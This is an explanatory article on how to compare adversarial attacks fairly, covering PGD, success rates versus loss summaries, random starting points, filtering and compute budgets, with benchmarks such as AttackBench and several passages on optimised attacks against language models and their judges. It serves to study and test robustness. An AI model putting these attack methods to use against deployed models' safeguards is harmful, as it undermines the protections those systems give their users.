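# Comparing adversarial attacks: success rate, maximum loss, average loss and head-to-head counts

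## What is compared when two attacks are compared

An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for an input on which a machine-learning model fails. The best-studied target is the image classifier, a model that takes a picture and returns a label. An attacker changes the pixels of a photograph, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a different label. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the idea to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters from 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to produce such inputs for neural networks, by following the gradient of an objective that expresses the attacker's goal.

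Researchers have published many attacks since then, usually with evidence that each new one beats the older ones. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations and criticized earlier comparisons for using different models, settings and amounts of computation. The ranking also matters to anyone testing a model's robustness, because a weak attack makes a fragile model look safe.

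### The parts of an attack

To run an attack, a researcher has to choose seven things: the model, the loss, the permitted set, the starting point, the search rule, the budget and the success criterion. Attributing a difference in results to one of them requires holding the other six fixed.

In the simplest setting, the attacker has full access to the target model and can compute gradients. In harder settings, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs.

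The loss is the number the attack tries to raise. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, which equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If *p* is 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and if *p* is 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. The researcher wants a wrong label, but the attack raises the loss because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the error count unchanged, which gives the search no direction to follow. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, therefore treat cross-entropy as a surrogate, a smooth stand-in for the error count. An attack can do well on the surrogate and less well on errors, or the reverse.

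Papers use different signs for the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pose the attacker's problem as maximising the loss, but describe their method as projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative loss. Gowal and colleagues note in a footnote that the steps are actually gradient ascent, but keep the acronym. *AttackBench* uses a loss that is large when the model is right and small when it is wrong, so its attacks minimise it. Since these are the same kind of search with different signs, a higher loss below means a better result for the attack. Many attacks on language models minimise a loss instead, and for those "lowest" should replace "highest" throughout.

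The permitted set contains the inputs the attack may use. For images, it is commonly every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount, often 8/255 of the full brightness range. Other domains need other limits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware, where the altered program must still do its harmful work while evading the detector. Much of the literature calls the size of the permitted set a "perturbation budget", which is easy to confuse with the budget proper, the amount of computation or number of model queries the attack may use.

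The starting point is the exact input at step 0, which may be the original photograph or a random point near it. These count as different starting points, even for the same photograph. The search rule turns one input into the next. The success criterion determines whether the final input counts as a failure of the model. For an image classifier, any wrong label usually counts, though some attackers want one particular wrong label.

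Minimum-norm attacks do not fit this scheme. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes them as looking for the smallest change that causes an error, so it is natural to score them by distance, where smaller is better. The comparisons below concern attacks that raise a loss inside a fixed permitted set.

This scheme is harder to apply to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that early work on images had a clear goal, a bounded set of changes and a loss to maximise, whereas attacks on language models usually lack clean versions of these. Researchers seldom limit the inputs, and they optimise a proxy for success, such as the probability that the reply opens with a set phrase. A judge, which can be a rule, a person or a model, then decides whether the output counts as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026),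 in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function that takes the prompt and the response and returns 0 or 1. The proxy and the judge may disagree, so the gap between loss and success can be wider than for a classifier.

### Projected gradient ascent

One search rule, projected gradient ascent, is enough to illustrate this. It became the standard attack on image classifiers after Mądry and colleagues used it both to test networks and to train them. It works as follows.

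1. Choose a starting point inside the permitted set, usually at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel this gives the direction, brighter or darker, that raises the loss. Move every pixel a small fixed step in its own direction.
3. If the result lies outside the permitted set, replace it with the nearest input inside. This is the projection.
4. Keep the input if its loss is the highest so far, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

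In symbols, with *x*ₖ for the input after *k* steps, α for the step size and *S* for the permitted set:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Proj_S ( *x*ₖ + α · sign(∇L(*x*ₖ)) )

If a pixel's original brightness is 0.500 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, the attack may set the pixel anywhere from 0.469 to 0.531. If the pixel is at 0.525 and a gradient step raises it by 0.010 to 0.535, the projection brings it back to 0.531.

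The rule uses only the local slope of the loss, so it can climb to the wrong maximum. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a three-class classifier whose input is a single number. From one side of the original input, the search climbs to an end of the permitted range where the model still answers correctly. From the other side, it climbs to the opposite end, where the model errs. A random start has a 50% chance of being on the side that leads to the error. Adding a restart, which is another run on the same example from a new random position, raises the chance of success to 1 − 0.5², or 75%. Gowal and colleagues' own attack targets a different wrong class on each restart, and in this example two runs always succeed. The two attacks are run on the same model and permitted set, with the same number of runs, and differ only in the loss.

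### From the experiment to a table

Suppose a researcher runs two attacks from each of several starting points and records the best loss from each run. The results form a table with a row for each starting point and a column for each attack. *AttackBench* does something similar on a larger scale, but records distances instead of losses. It runs every attack on the same samples and stops an attack that exceeds the query limit. It stores the best result for each sample under a label computed from the sample itself, so results can be matched even if two programs process the data in different orders.

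Each entry is a lower bound on the highest loss that any input in the permitted set can produce, because an attack may stop short of that maximum. Carlini and colleagues note that computing the true maximum is usually intractable, which is why researchers rely on attacks. When both attacks in a row search the same permitted set, their entries are lower bounds on the same unknown number, so the larger entry is closer to it. Entries in different rows cannot be compared this way, because each row may have a different maximum.

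A column heading such as "PGD" stands for one program with one group of settings, but doesn't identify either. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues score each attack by how close it comes to the best result any tested attack found. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, a variant of PGD called APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A researcher who used the second library's version as the baseline could beat "APGD" easily and learn little about the method.

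Nobody publishes the full table as the headline, so it has to shrink, and researchers shrink it in four common ways:

- The attack success rate is the share of rows in which an attack meets the success criterion.
- The maximum loss found is the highest entry in an attack's column, when the maximum runs over all its runs.
- The average loss is the mean of the column.
- The head-to-head count is the number of rows in which one attack has the higher entry.

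Unlike the other measures, the head-to-head count depends on each row of the table being a real pair, with both attacks starting from the same input. Shuffling the entries of one column would not change that column's success rate, maximum or average, but it could completely change the head-to-head count.

### Three questions a comparison may serve

People who ask which of two attacks is better may want to know quite different things.

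One question when comparing two attacks is which is the better optimiser, meaning which gets closer to the highest loss available from a given start. This matters to researchers who design search rules and to anyone who trains a model on the inputs an attack finds, as Mądry and colleagues did. Their training method is meant to keep the worst-case loss low, so it needs an attack that comes near that loss.

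Two attacks can also be compared by how often they break the model. If a spam message gets through a filter, it makes no difference to the filter's owner how wrong the filter was about it. An attack that pushes many inputs just over the decision boundary therefore does better on this measure than one that pushes a few inputs far beyond it.

The remaining question is how bad the worst failure is. Carlini and colleagues explain why ordinary testing is a poor way to answer this. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A deliberate search can do much better. However, the loss may not be the right measure of "bad". A very high cross-entropy means the classifier was confidently wrong, but a misread road sign may do the same damage whether or not the classifier was confident.

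The meaning of "stronger" depends on which of these questions is being asked. Gowal and colleagues call one attack stronger than another if it more often finds an input as bad as the worst one in the permitted set. This definition concerns breaking the model if "bad" means a wrong label, and optimisation if it means high cross-entropy. Chouldechova and colleagues make a related distinction, using a hypothetical new attack with a success rate of 0.65 and an existing one with a rate of 0.40. Saying that the new attack scored higher on those trials is a description, but calling it superior is an evaluative claim that requires an argument that the success rate captures what "superior" should mean. Carlini and colleagues add that no attack is strongest on every model, so even a well-argued claim of superiority should specify the models it covers.

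### An invented example

The following data are invented to make the summaries disagree. The target is a two-class classifier with cross-entropy loss. The model gives the wrong label when it assigns the correct one a probability below one half, so an attack succeeds when the loss exceeds −ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.693. Attacks A and B each make one run from each of the same ten starting points, with the same permitted sets and budget. Each entry is the highest loss that run reached.

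| Starting point | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 1.20 |

Attack A's result at starting point 10 is deliberately extreme. A loss of 6.00 means that the classifier gave the correct label a probability of about 0.25%, while attack B, from the same input, left that probability at about 30%. Losses on real data can vary much less. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient ascent from 100,000 random points around single test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, although they did not rule out isolated peaks that the method had missed. Because they compared runs of one attack around one image, we can't infer from their result how far two different attacks can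 diverge, or how much losses vary from one image to the next.

The four summaries of the table come out as follows.

| Summary | Attack A | Attack B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | B |
| Maximum loss found, over all runs | 6.00 | 1.20 | A |
| Average loss | 1.176 | 0.855 | A |
| Head-to-head count | 7 | 3 | A |

The single entry of 6.00 decides both the maximum and the average, so A's three-to-one lead on these measures is not enough to call it the better attack.

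## Starting from test examples or from random examples

The ten starting points in the invented table above could be held-out data, which are examples that the model's developers kept out of training, or random inputs, such as images of pure noise. A researcher would calculate all four summaries the same way in either case, but the results would support different conclusions.

Starting an attack from test examples supports claims about failures near real data. If an attack breaks a classifier on 60 of 100 test photographs, the estimand (the population quantity that this figure estimates) is the share of all similar photographs on which the attack would succeed. The estimate applies only to photographs like those in the test set, so a test set of sharp daylight pictures supports no claim about a camera that works at night.

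Starting from random examples supports claims about the search itself or about failures anywhere in input space. Researchers can use noise to test how well a search rule increases the loss, without the result depending on the peculiarities of one collection of photographs. They can also generate new noise for each test, which avoids accidentally tuning the attack to a fixed set. Failures found from noise are real, and may concern the owner of a system that accepts any input. But an attack's success rate on noise is not an estimate of its success rate on photographs.

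An attack can do well from one kind of starting point and badly from the other. For example, the training method of Mądry and colleagues lowers the loss around training photographs but does not directly lower it around noise. An attack that easily raises the loss when it starts from noise may therefore make little progress near a photograph.

### Four meanings of "random"

Papers use the word "random" for at least four different things, and only some of them are random examples in the sense above.

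The most common starting point is a random offset from a test example. *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) lists the offsets used in AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks on image classifiers. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, three of the attacks add a random number to every pixel, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, where ε is the largest permitted change. The fourth, FAB, uses half that range, so with a limit of 8/255, a pixel starts at most 4/255 from its original value. The limit is still measured from the original photograph, so any failure the attack finds is near real data.

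A random-example start in the full sense is different because the input is drawn entirely from noise, so no photograph lies at the centre of the permitted set.

An attack on a language model can use random tokens (words or word fragments) in either kind of start. Many attacks keep a request from a test set unchanged and edit a short string placed after it. If that string starts out random, the attack has a random offset around a test example. If the whole input is random, it has a random-example start. Some searches use neither. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a software framework for such searches, includes an example that starts from twenty exclamation marks. This string is fixed, so describing it as a random start would be inaccurate.

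The target output can also be random. In the *Claudini* (2026) benchmark, the model must produce text drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, so that the benchmark can measure the quality of the search without the shortcuts that meaningful targets offer. A random target does not determine which input the search starts from.

Checking what lies at the centre of the permitted set is therefore safer than checking whether step 0 involved chance. *Copy and Paste* (Diehl, Brunner and Knoll, 2019) describes attacks that begin from a real image of the wrong class and move step by step towards the image under attack. The result concerns the image under attack, even though the starting point is another real image.

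### Why the distribution must be stated

"We started from noise" is too vague to identify an experiment because it leaves out the noise distribution. If a researcher draws each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32 × 32 colour image uniformly between 0 and 1, the image's average brightness has a standard deviation of about 0.289/√3072, or 0.005. Practically every such image then has an average brightness within 0.02 of 0.5. Photographs vary much more in brightness, from night scenes to snowfields, so a comparison on uniform noise covers only a very narrow family of grey images. Gaussian noise with the mean and spread of real photographs produces a different family, and an attack may behave differently on it.

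Random starts vary just as much. Pigmans (2024), in the Delft University of Technology thesis *Improving Adversarial Attacks on Decision Tree Ensembles*, notes that one published attack draws its starts uniformly from the whole input space, another uniformly from around the example, and a third from a normal distribution centred on the example. Readers therefore need to know the distribution, not only that the starts are random, to reproduce any of these attacks.

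Pigmans also shows how the choice can mislead. The thesis studies models that combine many decision trees, each a chain of simple tests on the input. The attack must first find a misclassified point at random, then looks for one closer to the original example. Its score is the final distance, so smaller is better. By default, the attack adds to each feature a number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Pigmans tried narrower distributions, and with a standard deviation of 0.2 the average distance on a breast cancer dataset fell by around 15%.

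This apparently large improvement was misleading because the average left out about 10% of the examples, for which the narrow distribution had found no misclassified starting point. These were mostly hard examples, whose nearest misclassified input was far away. Pigmans then compared the settings on only the 88 examples that every setting had successfully attacked at least once. The 0.2 setting did slightly worse than the others, which performed almost equally.

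A full description of a random start includes the distribution, its centre and spread, any clipping to the valid range, and how unusable draws are handled. For tokens, it also includes the vocabulary, the length and any exclusions. The distribution determines whether the tokens are mostly rare, as in uniform draws from a vocabulary, or mostly common, as in draws weighted by ordinary usage.

### When a random example has no correct label

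A test photograph comes with a label, so a wrong answer is easy to recognise. For an image of noise, no answer from a list of animals and vehicles would be correct. The usual loss, −ln *p*, is also undefined, because *p* is the probability given to the correct label. The researcher therefore has to define failure in some other way.

The simplest solution is to choose a class in advance and count a success when the model predicts it. *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) did this by drawing a target class at random for each image from 1,000 possible classes. The attack lowers the cross-entropy of the chosen class, so any summary of the loss should report the lowest value instead of the highest. This test needs no correct label, so it applies in the same way to noise and to photographs.

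An attack could also count as successful whenever the model's answer changes from the one it gave at the starting point. This rule needs no target, but it measures instability rather than error. A classifier that switches from "dog" to "lorry" on an image of static has made no new mistake, since both answers were meaningless. Another rule could count any answer above a stated confidence as a failure by the classifier, on the grounds that a classifier should never be confident about noise. The success rate then depends heavily on the threshold, and some starting points may exceed it before the search begins.

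Attacks that start from random examples can be easier to score on language models. A judge that checks only for forbidden content in the reply can grade the reply to a random string as easily as the reply to a sensible request. But if the judge must decide whether the reply answers the request, it can't grade replies to inputs that contain no request.

### Choosing and filtering test examples

Test examples should come from data that shaped neither the model nor the attack. Training images are a poor choice because, as explained above, developers may have lowered the loss around them. Data used to tune the attack are also a poor choice, though less obviously, because the chosen settings may suit only those examples. On one dataset in Pigmans's thesis, starting points drawn some distance from the original example did better than the default on test points 1 to 100, but the same settings did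 worse on average than the default on the next 100.

The same care applies when a program learns to choose the starting points. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce starting points for attacks on images. They trained it on 800 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They tested it on new images from those 800 classes, images from the 200 held-out classes and images from a separate collection called ObjectNet, with 1,000 image pairs in each test.

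The next decision concerns examples that the model gets wrong before any attack. Suppose that there are 100 test examples, that the model already misclassifies 20 of them, and that the attack breaks 40 of the other 80. Three percentages are then possible:

- Dropping the 20 gives 40 of 80, or 50%. This is the chance of breaking an example that the model originally got right.
- Keeping the 20 and counting them as failures gives 60 of 100, or 60%. This is the total error rate under attack.
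- Keeping the 20 in the denominator but leaving them out of the numerator gives 40 of 100, or 40%. This is the share of all examples on which the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one.

All three correctly describe the same experiment. If *a* is the share of examples misclassified before the attack and *s* is the attack's success rate on the rest, the total error rate is *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*, which here is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

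When two attacks are run on the same model and the same examples, *a* is the same for both, so the choice between the filtered and full sets can't change which attack has the higher success rate. It does change the margin. A second attack that broke 48 of the 80 examples would lead by 10 points on the filtered set (60% against 50%) and by 8 points on the full set (68% against 60%).

Filtering can even change which of two models looks stronger. Suppose a second model gets only 5 of the 100 examples wrong to begin with, and the original attack breaks 50 of the other 95. The second model then looks weaker than the first on filtered examples, where the rates are about 53% and 50%, but stronger on all examples, where they are 55% and 60%. Filtering separately for each model also means that the models are tested on different sets of examples. Keeping only the examples that both models get right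 removes this problem, but it also leaves out examples on which the models differ.

Papers differ in how they treat examples that the model already misclassifies. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) reports accuracy after the attack, which is 100% minus the total error rate, for attacks with full access to the model. For attacks that could only query the model, it uses a sample of 300 images that the model had classified correctly. Pigmans dropped misclassified examples because their distance to a failure is zero. Melis and colleagues divide successes by all samples, but define an adversarial example as an altered version of a correctly classified input. Taken literally, that definition and that denominator would together give the 40% figure. If a paper prints the three counts (100, 20 and 40), readers can compute whichever percentage they need.

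The filter should depend only on the model's prediction for the original example, before either attack runs. Pigmans's narrow distribution shows the danger of selecting the examples in an attack's average based on that attack's failures. For the same reason, an example should stay in the set if the model classifies the original correctly and errs only after a random offset. The offset is part of the attack, so the attack has already succeeded at step 0.

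This is a good reason to report how well the starting examples do without any search. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) includes such a baseline for language models, with one random string per test request and no optimisation. The random strings did substantially worse than the paper's own attack in every setting where that attack had any success. Without this baseline, a reader could not tell how much of the attack's success came from the search and how much from adding random text.

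### How much the start changes the result

For strong gradient attacks near test images, an ordinary random offset seems to matter little. Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with and without its offsets on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For three models trained to resist attacks, success rates typically changed by at most 0.1 percentage points, or one image, and not always in the same direction. Each configuration used one fixed random seed, so differences this small can't show whether offsets help.

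A fourth model, whose defence works by making gradients uninformative, was more sensitive to the starting point. With only the first attack in the sequence, the offset raised the success rate from 64.3% to 65.6%. After all four attacks, the model failed on 86.5% of images without offsets and 86.3% with them. The later attacks seem to have compensated for the first attack's lower success rate when it started at the original image.

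Earlier results from Tashiro and colleagues suggest why these offsets have so little effect. They measured how far apart a classifier's outputs were at different starting points around the same image. With uniform offsets, the average distance was 0.38, so the outputs were nearly the same at every starting point. They proposed output-diversified initialisation instead.

1. Pick a random direction in the classifier's outputs, for example towards a higher score for "cat" and a lower one for "lorry".
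2. Take two gradient steps that change the image so as to move the outputs in that direction.
3. Start the ordinary attack from the resulting image, and pick a new direction for each restart.

Diversified starts raised the average distance to 6.41. They took two extra steps to compute, so Tashiro and colleagues shortened the attack that followed by two steps to keep the computation equal. With 20 restarts, a robust CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack fell from 46.06% with uniform starts to 44.45% with diversified ones. The drop was 1.2 points on ImageNet and 0.1 on MNIST. Diversified starts therefore helped, but a difference in tuning could also produce gains of this size.

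The effect is much larger for attacks that use only the model's final label. Diehl and colleagues changed only the starting images of one such attack, replacing them with copies of the image under attack that had small patches pasted in from images of the desired class. The median number of queries until success fell from 5,485 to 1,541, including the queries spent on finding the start. The gap in success rates first widened with the query budget and then narrowed. The new starts reached 29% instead of 4% after 500 queries, 63% instead of 25% after 2,500, and 90% instead of 80% after 15,000. Some of the pasted images already met the success criterion and needed no further search.

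More recent work on label-only attacks also finds that the start matters. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) compares its own starting directions with Gaussian noise, uniform noise and random images from another class. Using these alternatives severely reduced the attack's success rate. The paper's explanation is that a symmetric random direction is as likely to move a given pixel's brightness the wrong way as the right way, so its expected agreement with the useful direction is zero. *GuidedRay* (2026) treats the search for a first misclassified input as a separate stage, limited to 10,000 queries. It reports that stage's success rate and query count, including failed trials. Its more varied directions succeeded more often, and with fewer queries, than those of the older attack it builds on. Reporting the stage separately is useful because a single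 final success rate doesn't show whether failures came from a poor start or a poor search afterwards.

Shahgir and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence that starts can affect a ranking of attacks. Their targets were vision-language models, which take an image and reply in text. Each attack altered one image so that the model would describe it as if it were another. A language model acted as judge and counted a success if it scored the similarity of the two descriptions at 0.5 or more. The researchers ran three existing attacks for 300 steps, once from random offsets and once from starts produced by their trained network. These are the success rates, averaged over six models:

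| Attack | Familiar classes, random start | Familiar classes, learned start | ObjectNet, random start | ObjectNet, learned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAttack-v2 | 50.5% | 65.8% | 30.7% | 45.4% |
| MPCAttack | 48.5% | 59.9% | 31.6% | 40.9% |
| PRAFAttack | 61.6% | 69.0% | 43.0% | 52.0% |

On ObjectNet, MPCAttack leads MAttack-v2 by 0.9 points when both use random starts, but trails it by 4.5 points when both use learned starts. The 0.9-point lead may be chance, but the comparison would depend on the start even if the attacks were tied from random starts. On familiar classes, PRAFAttack beats MAttack-v2 whenever both have the same kind of start, but MAttack-v2 with a learned start beats PRAFAttack with a random one. Comparisons between attacks with different starts therefore need separate treatment.

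More computation reduced the advantage of learned starts but did not remove it. After 600 steps on familiar classes, PRAFAttack reached 66.8% from random starts and 70.2% from learned ones, a gap of 3.4 points, down from 7.4. The learned starts reached 53.4% with no gradient steps, which is most of the final 70.2%.

Averages like these can hide large differences between examples. Pigmans attacked 100 test points in each of nine datasets, with 1,000 random starts per point, and compared the results with the true optimum from an exact but slow method. For most points in the breast cancer data, every start led to the optimum. For most points in MNIST, none of the starts did, though a few points were easy. A test set full of points where every start reaches the optimum will make two starting methods look equal.

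Different starting points can also change the measured results without changing the conclusion. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares two image model designs under the same gradient attack. Giving each input three random starts raised the success rates, but the same design remained more vulnerable. This supports ranking models under one attack, but it is weaker evidence for ranking attacks, because some attacks may gain more than others from better starts, as happened with the three that Shahgir and colleagues tested.

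All these experiments start at or near real examples. Fort compared real images with noise directly. The attack was unusual because it looked for a single change that could be added to all 1,024 images to move each to its own target class. Fort ran it for 200 steps, twice on CIFAR-10 photographs and twice on noise images with the same mean and standard deviation. The number of images that reached their targets rose very similarly for photographs and noise.

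The result is suggestive, but it doesn't show that noise can replace test examples. Fort judged the similarity by eye, from two runs of each kind. The changes to the images were large by the usual standard of 8/255. The photographs were also unusual inputs for this classifier, because it was trained on larger images in the 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas CIFAR-10 has tiny images in ten different classes. Success meant reaching an arbitrary class, so the experiment measured how easily the search could make the classifier output that class, not how often the classifier can be made to err on images it would normally get right.

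### Reporting both kinds of start

Results from both test examples and random noise are worth reporting when, for instance, a paper claims that a new search rule is a better optimiser in general and also better at testing deployed models. They are also useful when a system must handle ordinary inputs but will accept anything, as a public text box does. If the attack wins from both kinds of start, that supports the general claim. If it wins only from noise, the search rule may still be interesting, but someone testing a classifier on photographs has no reason to prefer it. A paper that claims only that a model is fragile near real data can report results from test examples alone.

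The two sets of results should stay in separate tables, each with its own distribution, success criterion and denominator. Pooling them makes the success rate depend on how many starts of each kind the researcher used. Suppose attack A succeeds on 70% of test examples and 20% of noise images, and attack B on 60% and 40%. With 100 starts of each kind, B has the higher pooled success rate, 50% to 45%. With 180 test examples and 20 noise images, A has the higher rate, 65% to 58%.

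The pooled figure also doesn't estimate anything useful, since no system receives photographs and noise in a proportion that a researcher picked for convenience. If success means a wrong label on the photographs and a chosen label on the noise, the pooled rate combines two different events. Average losses have the same problem when half of them are cross-entropies for the correct label and the other half are cross-entropies for a target label.

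Reporting results separately for different sets of images is worthwhile even when all the images are real. Shahgir and colleagues' learned starts, without further search, succeeded on 53.4% of pairs from familiar classes, 40.8% from unseen classes and 19.9% from ObjectNet. The average of the three, 38%, would hide how poorly the starts alone work on a new collection of images.

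## Giving the attacks equal budgets, tuning and repeats

After choosing the starting points and before running any attack, a researcher should decide how much computation each attack may use, how to choose its settings and how many times to run it. A researcher who sees the results first can pick a query limit at which the favoured attack happens to lead, and readers of the final table can't detect this. A plan written in advance should state the unit and size of the budget, what counts towards it, how many settings each attack may try and on which examples, and the number of starting points and repeats.

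### Why equal iterations are not equal budgets

The obvious way to equalise budgets is to give both attacks the same number of iterations, but an iteration can involve very different amounts of work. In a forward pass, the model turns an input into an output. In a backward pass, the program works back through the model to compute a gradient. A plain gradient attack needs one of each per iteration. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues found implementations of two other attacks that compute the gradients of two class scores separately, which takes two backward passes. Some attacks also restart, or repeat the whole search with different values of an internal parameter. An invented example with 100 iterations per search shows how quickly the costs diverge:

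| Attack | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient attack | 200 |
| The same, with two backward passes per iteration | 300 |
| Plain attack, run from 5 random positions | 1,000 |
| Plain attack, run with 9 values of an internal parameter | 1,800 |

Two implementations of the same attack can also use very different amounts of computation. For DeepFool, which moves an input toward the nearest decision boundary, Cinà and colleagues recorded 256 forward and 255 backward passes with one software library, and 269 forward and 1,341 backward passes with another. The second implementation also gave worse results.

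The differences can be even larger for language models. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared three attacks over ten steps each. Each step of the gradient attack tests 128 candidate edits, which they count as 131 forward passes over the prompt, plus the compute needed to generate and judge a reply. The other two attacks try one new prompt per step. One takes the prompt from a stock of templates, and the other has a second language model rewrite it.

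On a model with 7 billion parameters, the rewriting attack succeeded on 97% of test requests within ten steps and the template attack on 94%. However, to reach a 50% success rate, the template attack needed 22.8 trillion arithmetic operations per request, the rewriting attack 38.9 trillion and the gradient attack about 400 trillion. The order of the first two attacks changes partly because the budget is measured in operations instead of steps and partly because the success level is different, so a claim that one is stronger should specify both the unit and the success level.

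### Choosing a unit

Each common unit of budget leaves something out, and attacks that rely on whatever it leaves out gain an advantage.

| Unit | What it leaves out | Attacks it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Queries sent to the model | Gradients and work outside the target model | Attacks that compute a lot between queries |
| Forward plus backward passes | The higher cost of a backward pass | Gradient attacks |
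| Floating-point operations (FLOPs) | Query limits, memory and parallel running | Attacks that use small helper models |
| Wall-clock time | Query limits and the amount of hardware used | Attacks with fast code or many parallel steps |

Cinà and colleagues use "query" to mean any forward or backward pass, whereas work on attacks without gradient access uses it to mean an input sent to the model. A limit of 2,000 queries therefore allows 1,000 ordinary gradient steps under the first definition and 2,000 under the second.

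Counting forward and backward passes equally also slightly favours gradient attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate that a forward pass through a language model takes 2*NL* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *L* the number of tokens, and use the standard estimate that a backward pass takes twice as many. A gradient step, which needs one pass of each kind, therefore uses as much computation as three forward passes but counts as two. With a cap of 2,000 passes, a gradient attack can use as much computation as 3,000 forward passes, while an attack that never computes gradients is limited to 2,000.

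FLOPs remove this distortion and do not depend on the hardware. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that they reduce the effect of code being well optimised for speed. When it compares different target models, it divides the FLOPs by the number of parameters, because otherwise an attack on a larger model would get fewer steps from the same budget.

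Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that ranking attacks by FLOPs also ranks them by time, energy and money, since each equals FLOPs times a factor set by the hardware or the contract. But the factor can differ between attacks on the same hardware. In one *AttackBench* test on CIFAR-10, a version of APGD took more than twice as long as another attack, DDN (642 seconds against 278), despite using about half as many passes (1,004 against 1,996). The shared computing cluster may explain some of this difference, but the attacks' code also matters.

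The best unit for measuring an attack's budget depends on who would run the attack. Queries suit an attacker who must use a paid or rate-limited service, while passes or FLOPs suit researchers who have full access to the model and are comparing search rules. Reporting a second unit is easy if the software records it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, records queries, time and FLOPs for every attack. It also separates the compute used to find a prompt from the compute used to sample replies to it, because some attacks use almost all their compute on repeated sampling.

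The plan also has to specify whether the judge's compute counts toward each attack's budget. In the experiments of Ehghaghi and colleagues, replies averaged 180 to 320 tokens, but the judge read 1,800 to 2,200 tokens for each one. By their formula, if the judge is as large as the target model, judging a reply takes roughly six to twelve times as much compute as generating it. Counting this compute for both attacks adds a similar amount to every step, which makes a low-compute attack and a high-compute one look more alike. If the attacker would not need the judge, its compute should be counted as part of the experiment, not the attack.

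### AttackBench

*AttackBench* is the largest attempt so far to compare gradient attacks under a common budget. Its 102 implementations come from six libraries and, where available, from the attacks' inventors. Cinà and colleagues ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 classifiers with the whole test set. They ran only 35 on four ImageNet classifiers, with 5,000 images, after dropping some that had done badly on CIFAR-10. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. All the attacks ran with their default settings except one, whose default search would have exceeded this limit.

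The benchmark measures the change an attack makes in four ways: the number of altered values, the sum of the changes, the straight-line distance and the largest change to any value. If an attack normally works inside a fixed permitted set, the benchmark tries sets of different sizes to find the smallest one in which the attack succeeds. It then calculates the score, called optimality, for each model as follows.

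1. For each image and attack, record the smallest change that caused an error before the passes ran out.
2. For each image, take the smallest change that any attack found. Together these values are the results of an imaginary best attack.
3. For each attack, plot the share of images that the model still classifies correctly against the permitted size ε. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner.
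4. Find ε₀, the size at which the imaginary best attack's curve reaches zero.
5. Measure the area under each curve between 0 and ε₀.
6. Compute the score from these areas, with ρ for the model's accuracy before any attack:

optimality = (ρε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the best attack)

An attack scores 1 if it matches the best result on every image, and 0 if it never succeeds with a change smaller than ε₀. The final score is the average over models.

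Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, attack A needs changes of sizes 1, 2, 4 and 4 to fool it, and attack B needs 2, 2, 2 and 5. The best results for each image are 1, 2, 2 and 4, so ε₀ is 4. Because every image was correct at the start, the area under a curve is the average size, counting anything above ε₀ as ε₀. The areas are 2.75 for A, 2.5 for B and 2.25 for the best results. A's optimality is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.25), or 0.71, and B's is 0.86. Optimality is an average, so it can disagree with a count of wins. Here A found the smaller change on two images and B on only one, but B's advantage on that image was larger.

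The score also depends on which attacks are in the pool. If they all miss an easy error, the imaginary best attack misses it too, and an attack can score near 100% despite missing it. In the CIFAR-10 ranking based on the largest change to any pixel, a version of APGD that aims at several wrong classes in turn scored highest, at 97.6%, and an attack called BB scored lowest, at 32%.

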